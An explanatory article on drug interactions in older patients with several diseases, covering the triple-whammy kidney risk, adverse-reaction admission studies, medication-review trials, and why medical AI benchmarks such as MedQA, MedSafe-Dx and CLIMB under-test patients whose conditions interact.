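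A prescribing cascade begins when someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a new disease and treats it with another drug. Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, often makes the ankles swell. A doctor who mistakes the swelling for fluid overload may add a diuretic. Diuretics raise uric acid, which can cause gout, and doctors commonly treat gout with an anti-inflammatory. The patient now takes three drugs instead of one, and the record shows a plausible diagnosis for each. The drugs' start dates are often the only clue to the cascade. The doctor in Dumbreck and colleagues' example avoided one by stopping amlodipine when he suspected it of causing his patient's swollen ankles.

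### An ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory

The 78-year-old with heart failure and a painful knee already takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic. Adding ibuprofen would cause several of these mechanisms to affect the kidneys at once.

The kidney filters blood in tiny knots of vessels. Each knot has a small artery leading in and another leading out, and the pressure between them pushes water and waste through the filter. The kidney can raise that pressure by widening the entry or narrowing the exit. The three drugs interfere as follows:

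1. The diuretic removes salt and water, so less blood reaches the kidney. Heart failure has already reduced the flow.
2. The kidney would normally compensate at the exit, where the hormone angiotensin II narrows the vessel. The ACE inhibitor blocks production of angiotensin II, so the exit stays wide.
3. The kidney would also compensate at the entry, where substances called prostaglandins widen the vessel. The anti-inflammatory blocks production of prostaglandins, so the entry narrows.

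Because less blood enters the kidney's filters and it can leave easily, the pressure inside them drops and they filter less. Waste and potassium then build up in the blood. Doctors call a sudden loss of kidney function like this acute kidney injury, and some call the three drugs the "triple whammy".

If this account is right, three drugs should be worse than two, because with only two the kidney keeps one way to compensate. Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, using the records of 487,372 UK patients who took blood pressure drugs. Over an average of 5.9 years, 2,215 of them went into hospital with acute kidney injury. The researchers matched each case with up to ten patients of the same age and sex who had not had a kidney injury, and compared the drugs the two groups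 had been taking. They grouped ACE inhibitors with angiotensin receptor blockers, which act on the same hormone.

| Anti-inflammatory added to | Rate of kidney injury, compared with the same drugs alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A diuretic | 1.02 | 0.81 to 1.28 |
| An ACE inhibitor or receptor blocker | 0.89 | 0.69 to 1.15 |
| Both | 1.31 | 1.12 to 1.53 |

The three drugs together raised the rate by 31%, and neither pair clearly raised it. The rate was 82% higher in the first 30 days of taking all three, and there was no detectable increase after 90 days. Lapi and colleagues suggest that some patients depend heavily on prostaglandins and develop problems quickly, and that people may also take more painkillers at first.

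The study found a risk with three drugs that it did not find with two, but its evidence that pairs are safe is weaker. In an accompanying editorial, *Safety of coprescribing NSAIDs with multiple antihypertensive agents*, Nitsch and Tomlinson point out that the confidence intervals for the pairs are wide. The records also missed painkillers bought without a prescription, and cases where a family doctor noticed an abnormal blood test result and stopped the drugs before the patient needed hospital care. The study also excluded people with existing kidney disease.

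The difference between three drugs and two is also less certain than it looks in the table. Dividing 1.31 by 1.02 gives 1.28, the extra effect of an anti-inflammatory when the patient takes an ACE inhibitor as well as a diuretic. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two estimates as independent, gives a 95% interval of about 0.97 to 1.69 for that ratio, so the data are just compatible with no difference between the three-drug combination and the diuretic pair. For the ACE inhibitor pair, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.47, with an interval of about 1.09 to 1.99, so the third drug does seem to matter there.

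Newer Japanese data also suggest that combining a diuretic with an anti-inflammatory is risky. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026) studied 92,880 patients who had at least one kidney injury, and compared periods in which the same person took different drugs. The rate of kidney injury with all three drugs was almost identical to the rate with just a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory (ratio 1.01, interval 0.86 to 1.19).

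Comparing people with themselves removes differences that don't change, such as sex or a long-standing disease, but not changes in health over time. In this study, the rate of kidney injury was almost ten times as high on a diuretic alone as on none of the drugs, far more than the drug itself could explain. Doctors start or increase diuretics when heart failure gets worse, and worsening heart failure injures kidneys. When Kunitsu and colleagues counted only each patient's first injury, the rate on all three drugs was less than half the rate on a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory. An ACE inhibitor is unlikely to protect the kidneys that much. Doctors may avoid giving one to patients who are already unwell. The study is good evidence that taking a diuretic with an anti-inflammatory is a concern, but it can't show that adding an ACE inhibitor adds no risk.

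The 78-year-old already takes both heart drugs and only wants to know about the painkiller, so an earlier study by the same Japanese group, *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* (Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues, 2025), fits their situation better. It followed 41,904 people who already took a diuretic with an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug and then started an anti-inflammatory. Their median age was 78, and 53% had heart failure. Kidney injury occurred at 20.0 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 9.6 in people who took only the first two drugs.

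Some of that doubling reflects why the drugs were prescribed. People often take anti-inflammatories for the fever and pain of an infection, which can itself injure the kidneys. A second analysis compared the month before a kidney injury with earlier months in the same patients. Anti-inflammatories were associated with about twice the odds of kidney injury before adjustment, and 44% higher odds (interval 17% to 78%) after adjustment for surgery and other drugs, including antibiotics. Newer anti-inflammatories such as celecoxib, which are easier on the stomach, were no safer for the kidneys than older ones.

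The risk from any one course of tablets is small. Of the 41,904 people, 54 (about one in 780) had a kidney injury, with a median follow-up of seven days. But several million people take these heart drugs, other painkillers are available, and the anti-inflammatory can also worsen heart failure, so advising this patient against ibuprofen is well supported. The right answer is less clear if the patient takes only a diuretic, so a test that uses the case should not treat that version as safe.

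### How the number of combinations grows

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs. A patient who takes $n$ drugs has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} \text{ sets of three.}$$

Five drugs make 10 pairs and 10 triples, while ten drugs make 45 pairs and 120 triples. The 79-year-old woman in Boyd and colleagues' example takes 12 drugs, which make 66 pairs and 220 triples. An eleventh drug adds ten pairs and 45 triples, so each new prescription requires a longer check than the last. Ten drugs and five diseases also make 50 drug-disease pairs, although each drug will be paired at least once with a disease it was prescribed to treat.

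Nobody could study all of these combinations in patients, and reference works mostly list interactions in pairs. Checking pairs is often enough. For example, a clinician who looked up ibuprofen with each of the 78-year-old's heart drugs would find a warning for both pairs.

Most combinations are harmless, and many of those listed as interactions rarely cause harm. *Factors Associated with the Practice of Assessing Drug–Drug Interactions Among Pharmacists* cites a meta-analysis of hospital patients that estimated the prevalence of potential interactions at 64.9% and of clinically evident ones at 17.2%. Software that warns about every listed pair therefore gives many warnings that clinicians learn to ignore.

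### How often medicines put people in hospital

An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from the use of a medicine. Hospital studies usually count adverse drug reactions, a narrower group that excludes overdoses. For years the standard British figure came from a 2004 study by Munir Pirmohamed and colleagues, in which adverse reactions accounted for 6.5% of admissions to two hospitals in the Liverpool area.

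In *Adverse drug reactions, multimorbidity and polypharmacy*, Osanlou, Walker and colleagues (2022) reviewed one month of medical admissions at the larger of the two hospitals from the 2004 study. Of the 1,187 admissions that lasted more than 24 hours, an adverse drug reaction was the main reason for 145 and contributed to another 51. Together these made up 16.5% of the admissions reviewed, two and a half times the 2004 figure. Four patients died directly from a reaction. The reviewers judged about 40% of the reactions avoidable or possibly avoidable.

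Much of the increase may come from better detection and a different sample. The newer study left out surgical patients and the smaller hospital, and it used specialists in drug safety as reviewers. Researchers also now recognise harms that they missed in 2004. Steroid inhalers accounted for 27 of the 218 patients with a reaction, and nearly all 27 had pneumonia. The *British National Formulary* listed that risk only after a later study. Osanlou and colleagues rated 43% of the reactions only "possible", the lowest of the three grades of certainty they reported.

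Interactions between drugs possibly or probably caused the reaction in 64 of the 218 patients (29%). Those 64 cases were about 5% of all admissions. Most reactions involved the known effect of a drug, so a doctor could in principle have foreseen them. Diuretics were the most common cause, usually by damaging the kidneys or disturbing the balance of salts in the blood.

Anti-inflammatories caused 11.8% of the reactions in 2004, but under 1% in the newer study. Osanlou and colleagues suggest that prescribers have become more careful with them in older people, and that doctors more often add a drug to protect the stomach. Those stomach drugs had become a common cause of reactions themselves, mostly mild falls in magnesium or sodium. The low figure for anti-inflammatories is reassuring about prescriptions, but it may result from prescribers' caution, which doesn't protect a patient who buys ibuprofen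 on a chatbot's advice.

Other studies give very different numbers:

- *Prevalence of urgent hospitalizations caused by adverse drug reactions* (2024) found that reactions caused 5.0% of hospital admissions for acute medical illness.
- Waldron, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Contexts and mechanisms relevant to General Practitioner (GP) based interventions*, cite an Irish figure of 8.8% for older people, with 57% of those admissions potentially avoidable.
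- *Comprehensive Multimorbidity Patterns in Older Patients Are Associated with Quality Indicators* reports that 20.7% of a group of older hospital patients had a reaction detected on admission, whether or not it was the reason they came.
- *Clinical outcomes of adverse drug reaction-related hospital admissions in older adults* cites a review in which the share of older people's admissions ranged from 3.3% to 23.1%.

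The estimates vary largely because the studies covered different patients and differed on whether a drug reaction had to cause the admission or only contribute to it. In the studies that counted causes, drug reactions caused roughly one in twenty to one in six medical admissions, but the higher figure comes from a single month in one hospital.

Outside hospital, adverse drug reactions are common but usually mild. *Adverse drug reactions and associated patient characteristics in older community-dwelling adults* followed 592 people aged 70 or over in 15 Irish general practices for six years. Of these, 26.9% had at least one recorded reaction. Doctors sent patients to hospital as an emergency for eight of the 211 reactions, and none of the 211 was classed as severe.

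### Whether more drugs mean more harm

People who take more medicines have more adverse reactions. In Liverpool, patients with a reaction took an average of 10.5 medicines, while patients without one took 7.8. Each extra medicine was associated with 10% higher odds of a reaction, after adjustment for age and liver disease. If that increase held across the whole range, someone on ten medicines would have about 1.6 times the odds of someone on five.

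However, sicker people take more drugs, and illness itself makes reactions more likely and more serious. Osanlou and colleagues could not separate the effects of illness and drugs. They left the number of diseases out of their adjustment because it was too closely correlated with the number of medicines. *Prevalence of urgent hospitalizations caused by adverse drug reactions* adjusted for a score of other illnesses and for chronic kidney disease, and people with polypharmacy still had 2.66 times the odds of admission for a reaction (interval 2.00 to 3.54). The illness score was no longer associated with admission after adjustment. This suggests that the drugs contribute to the risk independently of illness, though a single score is a crude measure of how ill someone is.

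These studies also count only harm. A diuretic that causes one patient to be hospitalized with kidney injury may prevent many other patients from being hospitalized with heart failure. Osanlou and colleagues note that their data include neither the benefits of the drugs nor how many people take each one. Stopping justified drugs just to shorten the list could therefore do harm, and only a trial can show whether reducing drugs carefully helps.

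### Lists of drugs to avoid in older people

Clinicians who want to shorten a patient's list of medicines often start from published criteria, such as the Beers Criteria. These first appeared in 1991 for nursing home residents, and the American Geriatrics Society now maintains them. They list drugs that most people over 65 should avoid, drugs to avoid with particular diseases, drugs that need extra caution, combinations to avoid, and drugs to avoid or reduce when the kidneys are weak. One entry lists anti-inflammatories as drugs to avoid in people with symptomatic heart failure.

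Irish doctors first published STOPP/START in 2008. STOPP lists prescriptions that may be inappropriate, such as benzodiazepines (sedatives like diazepam) for four weeks or longer. START lists treatments that doctors often leave out, such as an ACE inhibitor in some kinds of heart failure or a laxative for people who regularly take opioids. START matters because a patient with many diseases can take too many drugs and still lack one they need.

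Expert panels compile both lists by reviewing the evidence and voting on each item until enough members agree. Few trials include frail people with many diseases, so many items are based on observational studies like those above or on knowledge of how the drug works. Both lists call their drugs "potentially" inappropriate because a patient may have a good reason to take one.

Some items also leave the hardest part to the clinician. In a large European trial of STOPP/START, more than a third of recommendations came from a single criterion, which advises stopping any drug prescribed without an evidence-based reason. To apply it, clinicians need to know why the patient takes the drug and whether that reason still holds, which they can't learn from the drug's name alone.

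### What happens when doctors review the medicines

That trial, *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021), tested a medication review, a check of all a patient's medicines for problems, with proposals to stop, start or change them. The 2,008 patients were in hospital in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium or Ireland. All were at least 70, had three or more chronic conditions and took five or more drugs, with a median of nine. The researchers randomised patients in groups according to their hospital doctor. In one arm, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's medicines using software that applied STOPP/START, then discussed the proposals with the patient and the hospital doctor. This took an average of 97 minutes per patient. Patients in the other arm received usual care.

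The reviewers found something to change in 86% of patients and made an average of 2.75 recommendations per patient who received the review. Two months later, 62% of the patients with a recommendation had at least one in place. But over the following year, 21.9% of the review group had a drug-related hospital admission, compared with 22.4% of the usual-care group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of admission over time, was 0.95 (interval 0.77 to 1.17). The review group had slightly fewer deaths, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Stopping the drugs did no detectable harm.

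Blum and colleagues conclude that the reviews reduced inappropriate prescribing without reducing admissions, but their comparison of the two groups does not really support the claim about prescribing. At two months, 41.8% of the review group and 42.1% of the usual-care group were taking a drug they did not need by the STOPP criteria. Clinically significant drug-drug interactions remained in 55.5% and 58.3%, and the average number of long-term drugs was about 11 in both. Doctors carried out many of the recommendations, but patients in usual care seem to have ended up with much the same prescriptions. One long review in hospital largely did not change what patients were taking two months later, so the trial is a poor test of whether better prescribing prevents admissions.

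The content of the recommendations may also have mattered, because many concerned laxatives, vitamin D or duplicate drugs, which rarely affect whether someone goes into hospital. Doctors seldom followed some of the recommendations most likely to prevent an admission. They started the recommended ACE inhibitor for heart failure or coronary disease in only 24% of cases, perhaps because the patients already took so many drugs.

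Two other trials that Blum and colleagues discuss gave similar results. In SENATOR, which enrolled 1,537 older hospital patients, doctors followed only about 15% of the software-generated advice they received, and adverse reactions did not fall. A trial of 3,904 people in general practice found no difference in unplanned admissions or deaths after two years of electronic support for stopping drugs. A third, earlier trial of 368 people aged 80 or over in one hospital reported an 80% fall in drug-related readmissions after ward pharmacists reviewed patients' drugs, but no independent assessor checked which readmissions the drugs had caused.

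The most encouraging large result comes from a Danish trial of 1,499 patients with polypharmacy. The medication review continued after discharge, with motivational interviews for patients and phone calls to those who cared for them outside hospital. Readmissions for any reason fell by about a quarter over 180 days. Drug-related readmissions fell by a fifth, but the confidence interval included no effect. If follow-up made the difference, a correct list of drug changes is only part of what helps the patient. A language model that agreed with STOPP/START on every drug would match the OPERAM reviewers at producing that list, but their patients were admitted to hospital about as often as the control group.

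## What a high score on single-condition questions can and cannot show

A model that answers 96% of MedQA questions correctly almost certainly knows the standard tests and treatments for common diseases. It is harder to tell from the score whether the model can also handle cases where those treatments conflict. Judging that requires knowing how many of the questions contain a conflict and whether the model's few errors were on those questions.

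### A score is a weighted average

Sort the questions in a test into kinds. Let $w_k$ be the share of questions of kind $k$, and $a_k$ the model's accuracy on them. The overall score is then

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are interaction cases. A model that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right scores 95%. Another model that makes 50 errors scattered at random also scores 95%, but it gets about 95% of the interaction cases right. The overall score does not distinguish between the two models.

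The formula also gives the lowest accuracy on interaction cases that is compatible with a given score. At worst, every error falls on an interaction case. If these cases make up a share $w$ of the test, accuracy on them is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - S}{w}$$

OpenAI's o1 scored 96.52% on MedQA. If a fifth of the questions involved interactions between conditions, o1 must have answered at least about 83% of those correctly. If one in twenty did, the minimum is about 30%, and if fewer than about 3.5% did, o1 could have missed all of them and still earned the same score.

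Nobody seems to have published this share for MedQA or HealthBench, but there are figures for related groups of patients. For *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer health queries from six public test sets, including HealthBench. Two physicians checked a sample and found 97% of the labels reasonable. Only 4.6% of the queries were explicitly about someone over 65, and 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, but in a national survey, chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices.

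Neither figure measures multimorbidity, and people ask chatbots different questions than they ask doctors. But a gap this large can change a score considerably. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions about managing chronic disease and 95% of all others. It scores about 94% if the chronic disease questions make up 5.5% of the test, and about 85% if they make up 39%. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that these benchmarks provide almost no evidence about whether models do worse on the neglected groups.

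### More decisions, or decisions that interact

Models may do worse on complex patients simply because these patients need more decisions. If a model gets each decision right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ decisions right with probability $p^n$. For six decisions at 95% each, that is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

so about a quarter of patients would get at least one wrong decision. To get all six right for 95% of patients, the model would need 99.1% accuracy on each.

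Real errors are rarely independent. A model that overlooks a kidney result may get several drugs wrong for the same patient, which concentrates the errors in fewer patients. If a model is 95% accurate on each of six decisions, the share of patients with no errors can range from 70%, if no patient has more than one error, to 95%, if the errors always occur together. This range applies even if the patient's conditions do not interact.

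*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 201 multimorbidity cases. The models got every required part of the answer right in only 32% to 38% of cases (the all-parts score), but the paper's automated check found unsafe recommendations in at most 0.5% of cases. A low all-parts score may therefore reflect long answers more than dangerous ones.

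In a true interaction failure, the model handles each condition alone but not the two together. For example, Xie and Du found a conflict over SGLT2 inhibitors, which the guidelines recommend for diabetes with poor kidney function but not for patients with low blood pressure. A model that suggests the drug whenever it finds diabetes with poor kidney function would be right about a patient with neither problem or only one of them, but wrong about the same patient with both, so separate questions on each problem would not reveal the error.

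The interaction contrast measures this kind of failure. Write $e_{AB}$ for the error rate with both conditions, $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the rates with one, and $e_0$ for the rate with neither:

$$IC = e_{AB} - e_A - e_B + e_0$$

Suppose a model errs in 2% of cases with neither condition, 5% with only the first, 6% with only the second, and 30% with both. The first condition adds 3 points to the error rate and the second adds 4. If these effects added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 3 + 4 = 9%. The actual rate is 21 points higher, and this difference is the contrast (30 − 5 − 6 + 2). A researcher who only compared patients with both conditions to patients with just the first would report a rise of 25 points, 4 of which come from the second condition alone.

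Using the contrast means assuming that the conditions' effects on the error rate add up when the conditions don't interact. At low error rates, this is nearly the same as assuming that the conditions cause errors independently, which would give 8.9% instead of 9% in the example. The difference is larger at high error rates. If a model errs in 10% of cases with neither condition and 40% with either one alone, adding the effects gives an expected error rate of 70% with both, while independence gives 60%. A model with 60% errors would then have a contrast of −10 points without handling the combination especially well. Researchers should therefore publish all four error rates along with the contrast. They should also check for other explanations of a positive contrast, because cases with two conditions usually have longer descriptions, and the extra length might itself cause errors.

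### How case selection removes complex patients

Test questions need clear answers, and questions about complex patients often don't have them. Selection against these patients begins in the exams that supply benchmark questions. Bezzina and Pope (2023), in *Multimorbidity and the need to rethink Medical Education*, report that the content map for the UK's new medical licensing exam does not contain the word "multimorbidity", and that the medical expertise objectives of a Canadian qualifying exam cover only individual diseases or symptoms. They suggest that questions with a single best answer may teach students to focus on one disease at a time. This is only indirect evidence about MedQA, whose English questions come from US exams.

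Benchmark developers then select again, and the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies measured what its own selection left out. Its benchmark, described in *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), uses synthetic patients. The model reads a short summary of a patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, lists up to five diagnoses, and may flag one as concerning. Cortico scores whether the model flags patients who need an urgent referral or a test that a family doctor's surgery can't do, and whether it leaves the others to routine care.

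Fixed rules label each patient as serious or benign, or set the case aside if the summary does not give enough information to decide. Of 109,938 adults in the test portion of the dataset, the rules set aside 26,526, or 24%. One rule sets aside patients with swelling who have a history of heart failure, cirrhosis or kidney disease, because the swelling might mean that the older disease is getting worse, and a doctor would need blood tests and vital signs to find out. This rule removes 97% of the adults whose diagnosis is localized swelling. It is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it removes patients much like the 78-year-old with heart failure.

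In an audit of 150 cases, Cortico compared models' answers with a reference based on the medical literature. By that reference, 27.0% of answers were unsafe on the difficult cases that had been set aside, compared with 14.8% on the cases that were kept. For the two strongest models, the rate was two to four times as high on the set-aside cases. If the average rates held for the whole dataset, about 17.7% of answers would be unsafe. Dropping the set-aside cases would lower that overall rate by only about three points, but it would hide a group in which unsafe answers are nearly twice as common.

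But the audit is weak evidence about multimorbidity. Cortico set cases aside because they were ambiguous, not because the patients had several diseases. Each synthetic patient has one current condition, and other diseases appear only in the history. The reference is also AI-written. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the cases, and Cortico's authors settled the disagreements with help from Claude Opus 5.5. Clinicians were still checking the ratings when Cortico released the results on 1 October 2026.

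All three of those models also appear in Cortico's ranking, which uses 640 serious and 260 benign cases from the kept group. These are the top ten of 20 models:

| Rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Serious cases missed | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 69.5 to 77.3 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.1 | 66.0 to 75.9 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.2 | 65.3 to 73.1 | 2.0% | 29.2% |
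| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 64.8 to 72.9 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 63.6 to 73.2 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| 6 | GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 62.2 to 71.6 | 2.2% | 28.5% |
| 7 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2 | 58.5 to 69.4 | 3.3% | 29.6% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.5 | 56.2 to 66.5 | 3.4% | 32.7% |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 55.8 to 65.6 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| 10 | Grok 4.7 | 60.8 | 55.2 to 65.9 | 3.1% | 32.3% |

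Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* scores models on their average penalty for errors, not their percentage of correct answers. The penalty is 7 points for missing a serious case, and 1 point for flagging the wrong danger in a serious case or flagging a benign case. Cortico averages these penalties, giving serious and benign cases equal weight, and compares the result with a policy of flagging every patient for a possible heart attack. That policy scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. Claude Opus 5.5's average penalty was about 0.23, against 0.87 for flagging everyone, a reduction of 73.5%. Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6 because it missed almost half of the serious cases. The leaderboard names no clear leader because the differences among the top five models could be due to chance.

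### Whether exam questions already test interactions

Exam questions often mention a patient's other illnesses. If those illnesses frequently change the correct answer, interaction cases make up more of MedQA than in the examples above, and a high score is more reassuring.

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*. They removed one kind of information at a time from MedQA questions and gave the shortened versions to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing the past history lowered accuracy, so it does affect some answers, but removing the examination findings or test results lowered accuracy more. "Past history" here included family history and substance use as well as earlier illnesses. It may have mattered mainly as a clue to the diagnosis, as when years of smoking point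 to lung cancer, rather than because it revealed a second disease that makes the usual treatment unsafe.

Lim and colleagues also sorted the MedQA test questions by subject, classing 604 as diagnosis and 386 (30%) as treatment and management. Conflicts between treatments will mostly arise in the treatment and management questions, and probably in only a minority of them.

In another audit, Warner and colleagues had a physician check whether samples of questions from MedQA and three other sets were clear, had enough context and offered correct answers. Some MedQA questions could not be answered because they depended on a missing photograph. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared MedQA with notes from a large academic hospital. The real notes contained far more medical concepts, and MedQA leaned more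 towards diagnosis than treatment. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues describe the exam cases as streamlined to what the question requires, but the man with chlamydia in Jin and colleagues' example also had diabetes, which did not matter to the question.

The share of MedQA questions that depend on an interaction between illnesses is unknown. Clinicians could measure it by deleting the second illness from each question and recording whether the correct answer changes. The share is probably not zero, since exam writers like to test well-known dangers such as giving a beta blocker to a patient with asthma.

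Well-known dangers may also be the easiest for models to identify. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built questions from published drug-safety rules, then changed one fact about the patient so that a rule began or stopped applying. Across 28 models, average accuracy on the changed questions was 84.5% when the deciding fact was pregnancy, but 39.1% when it was another drug and 30.0% when it was another condition. A model could do well on the interactions that exams favour and still fail on the ones that matter for an older patient with several diseases.

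### Why a ranking is not a safety level

Better models tend to do better on every test, so a benchmark without interaction cases might still rank models correctly. A hospital choosing between two models may need little more than that ranking.

Hou and colleagues' results mostly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and GPT-5 second on both ordinary questions and those with a changed fact. Some lower-ranked models switched order. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the medical model Lingshu-32B by 11 points on the ordinary questions but lost to it by 5 on the changed ones.

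Rankings can also stay nearly the same when a test changes substantially. In *From Small to Large* (2026), AI reviewers checked the official answers to 612 medical questions and rejected 125 of them. Removing those 125 questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points but changed their order only by breaking a tie. If removing that many questions barely affects the ranking, researchers can't expect to learn from it how models do on a small group of questions such as the interaction cases.

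Other comparisons give less support to exam rankings. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten real patient notes that involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on MedQA, 71% to 54%, but lost on the notes, 28% to 48%. Across all seven models in the study, the correlation between MedQA accuracy and accuracy on the notes was about −0.06, calculated from the published figures. These models are old, though, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which is weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

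*FDARxBench* (2026) includes questions that require combining several passages from drug documents. Across ten models, scores on these questions correlated at −0.41 with MedQA scores. With so few models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.83 to 0.30. The data therefore don't show that models with better MedQA scores do worse on them, but they make a strong positive relationship unlikely for these ten models. One possible reason is that MedQA is saturated.

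A hospital could not tell from even a perfect ranking whether the best model is good enough. Suppose every model's accuracy on interaction cases were half its MedQA score. The models would rank in the same order on both, but a model that scored 96% on MedQA would get only 48% of the interaction cases right.

In Hou and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and answered 87.7% of the ordinary questions correctly. But when they paired questions that differed in one fact about the patient, it got both right in only 48.3% of the pairs. Not all such errors are dangerous. Most models more often kept a warning that no longer applied than missed one that did, and an unnecessary warning may only deprive the patient of a useful drug. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also got wrong about a quarter of the questions in which a change in the patient made a warning apply.

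Cortico's ranking has the same limitation. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first and GPT-5.2 ranks ninth, yet they missed almost the same share of serious cases, 1.9% and 2.0%. GPT-5.2 ranks lower mainly because it flagged more benign patients. Models with similar scores can also fail different patients. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 13 of the 640 serious cases, but 11 of them were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. Claude Opus 5.5 missed none of those 25, but it missed seven of the eight serious cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

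## Missing the second diagnosis

Suppose that no doctor had yet diagnosed the 78-year-old's heart failure, and they told the chatbot only about their painful knee, swollen ankles and getting breathless on the stairs. A model that recognises arthritis but not heart failure would have no basis for warning against ibuprofen, even if it correctly answers questions about the drug's danger in heart failure.

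*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models recognise several conditions in the same patient. Six models had to diagnose invented patients with one to four conditions, either from a complete record or by interviewing the patient.

### How CLIMB builds a patient

CLIMB takes its material from two sources. DDXPlus is a public set of over a million synthetic records, each describing a patient with one of 49 conditions that can cause a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. ePOCT+ is a decision algorithm for the care of sick children under 15, which researchers tested in a trial in Tanzania. A program builds each patient from one of the two sources:

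1. It draws between one and four conditions, favouring common ones and ones that often occur together.
2. It collects the findings that the source links to each condition, such as symptoms and medical history. For DDXPlus, it takes one record per condition, from people of the same sex and similar age.
3. It merges the findings. If they contradict each other, or if a condition has no finding of its own left, it starts again with the same number of conditions.
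4. It adds one or two unrelated complaints, choosing those that are common in a population survey more often. The number of complaints added doesn't depend on the number of conditions, so they can't explain why patients with more conditions are harder to diagnose.

In the first step, if the program has already drawn a set of conditions $R$, the probability that it draws condition $d$ next is

$$p(d \mid R) \propto P(d) \prod_{d' \in R} \ell(d, d'), \qquad \ell(d, d') = \frac{P(d, d')}{P(d)\,P(d')}$$

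Here $P(d)$ is how common the condition is, and $\ell$ is how often two conditions occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If influenza and bronchitis each affected 10% of patients, 1% would have both by chance. If 3% had both, $\ell$ would be 3, and drawing one condition would triple the weight of the other.

For ePOCT+, Kesmen and colleagues calculated these ratios from 36,779 records of children's consultations. No DDXPlus record has two conditions, so a language model estimated the ratios. Clinicians verified which pairs the program should exclude as impossible, but the paper reports no similar check of the ratios. The DDXPlus combinations are therefore plausible but may not be typical of real patients. Many of the conditions are also short illnesses. A patient with influenza and an ear infection counts as having two conditions in CLIMB, but does not have multimorbidity.

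### Scores from the whole record and from an interview

The test has 800 patients from each source, 200 with each number of conditions. In one version, the model receives the opening complaint and every finding. In the other, it receives only the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, and can ask up to 20 questions. Another language model plays the patient and answers from the record. Both versions supply a list of possible diagnoses and state that the patient may have more than one disease. The interview instructions also tell the model to keep investigating after it finds one likely diagnosis.

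The main score is the share of patients for whom the model names the exact set, meaning every true condition and nothing else. The Jaccard score gives partial credit. If $\hat{D}$ is the set of conditions the model names and $D$ is the true set, it is

$$J = \frac{|\hat{D} \cap D|}{|\hat{D} \cup D|}$$

For example, if a patient has influenza and bronchitis and the model predicts influenza and laryngitis, only one of the three conditions is in both the patient's diagnoses and the model's predictions, so the score is 1/3.

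No model found the exact set in more than 10% of interviews from either source. The table gives the DDXPlus results, with the whole-record score first and the interview score second.

| Exact set found (%), record / interview | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash | GPT-5.6 | Gemma-4 | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 76 / 22 | 44 / 14 | 30 / 27 | 26 / 2 | 21 / 8 | 9 / 4 |
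| Two conditions | 23 / 8 | 22 / 9 | 10 / 6 | 10 / 2 | 11 / 0 | 4 / 1 |
| Three conditions | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Four conditions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Most models did badly even when the patient had only one condition. Given the whole record, they named the true condition for an average of 89% of these patients, but they named about two conditions per patient, so at least one was usually wrong.

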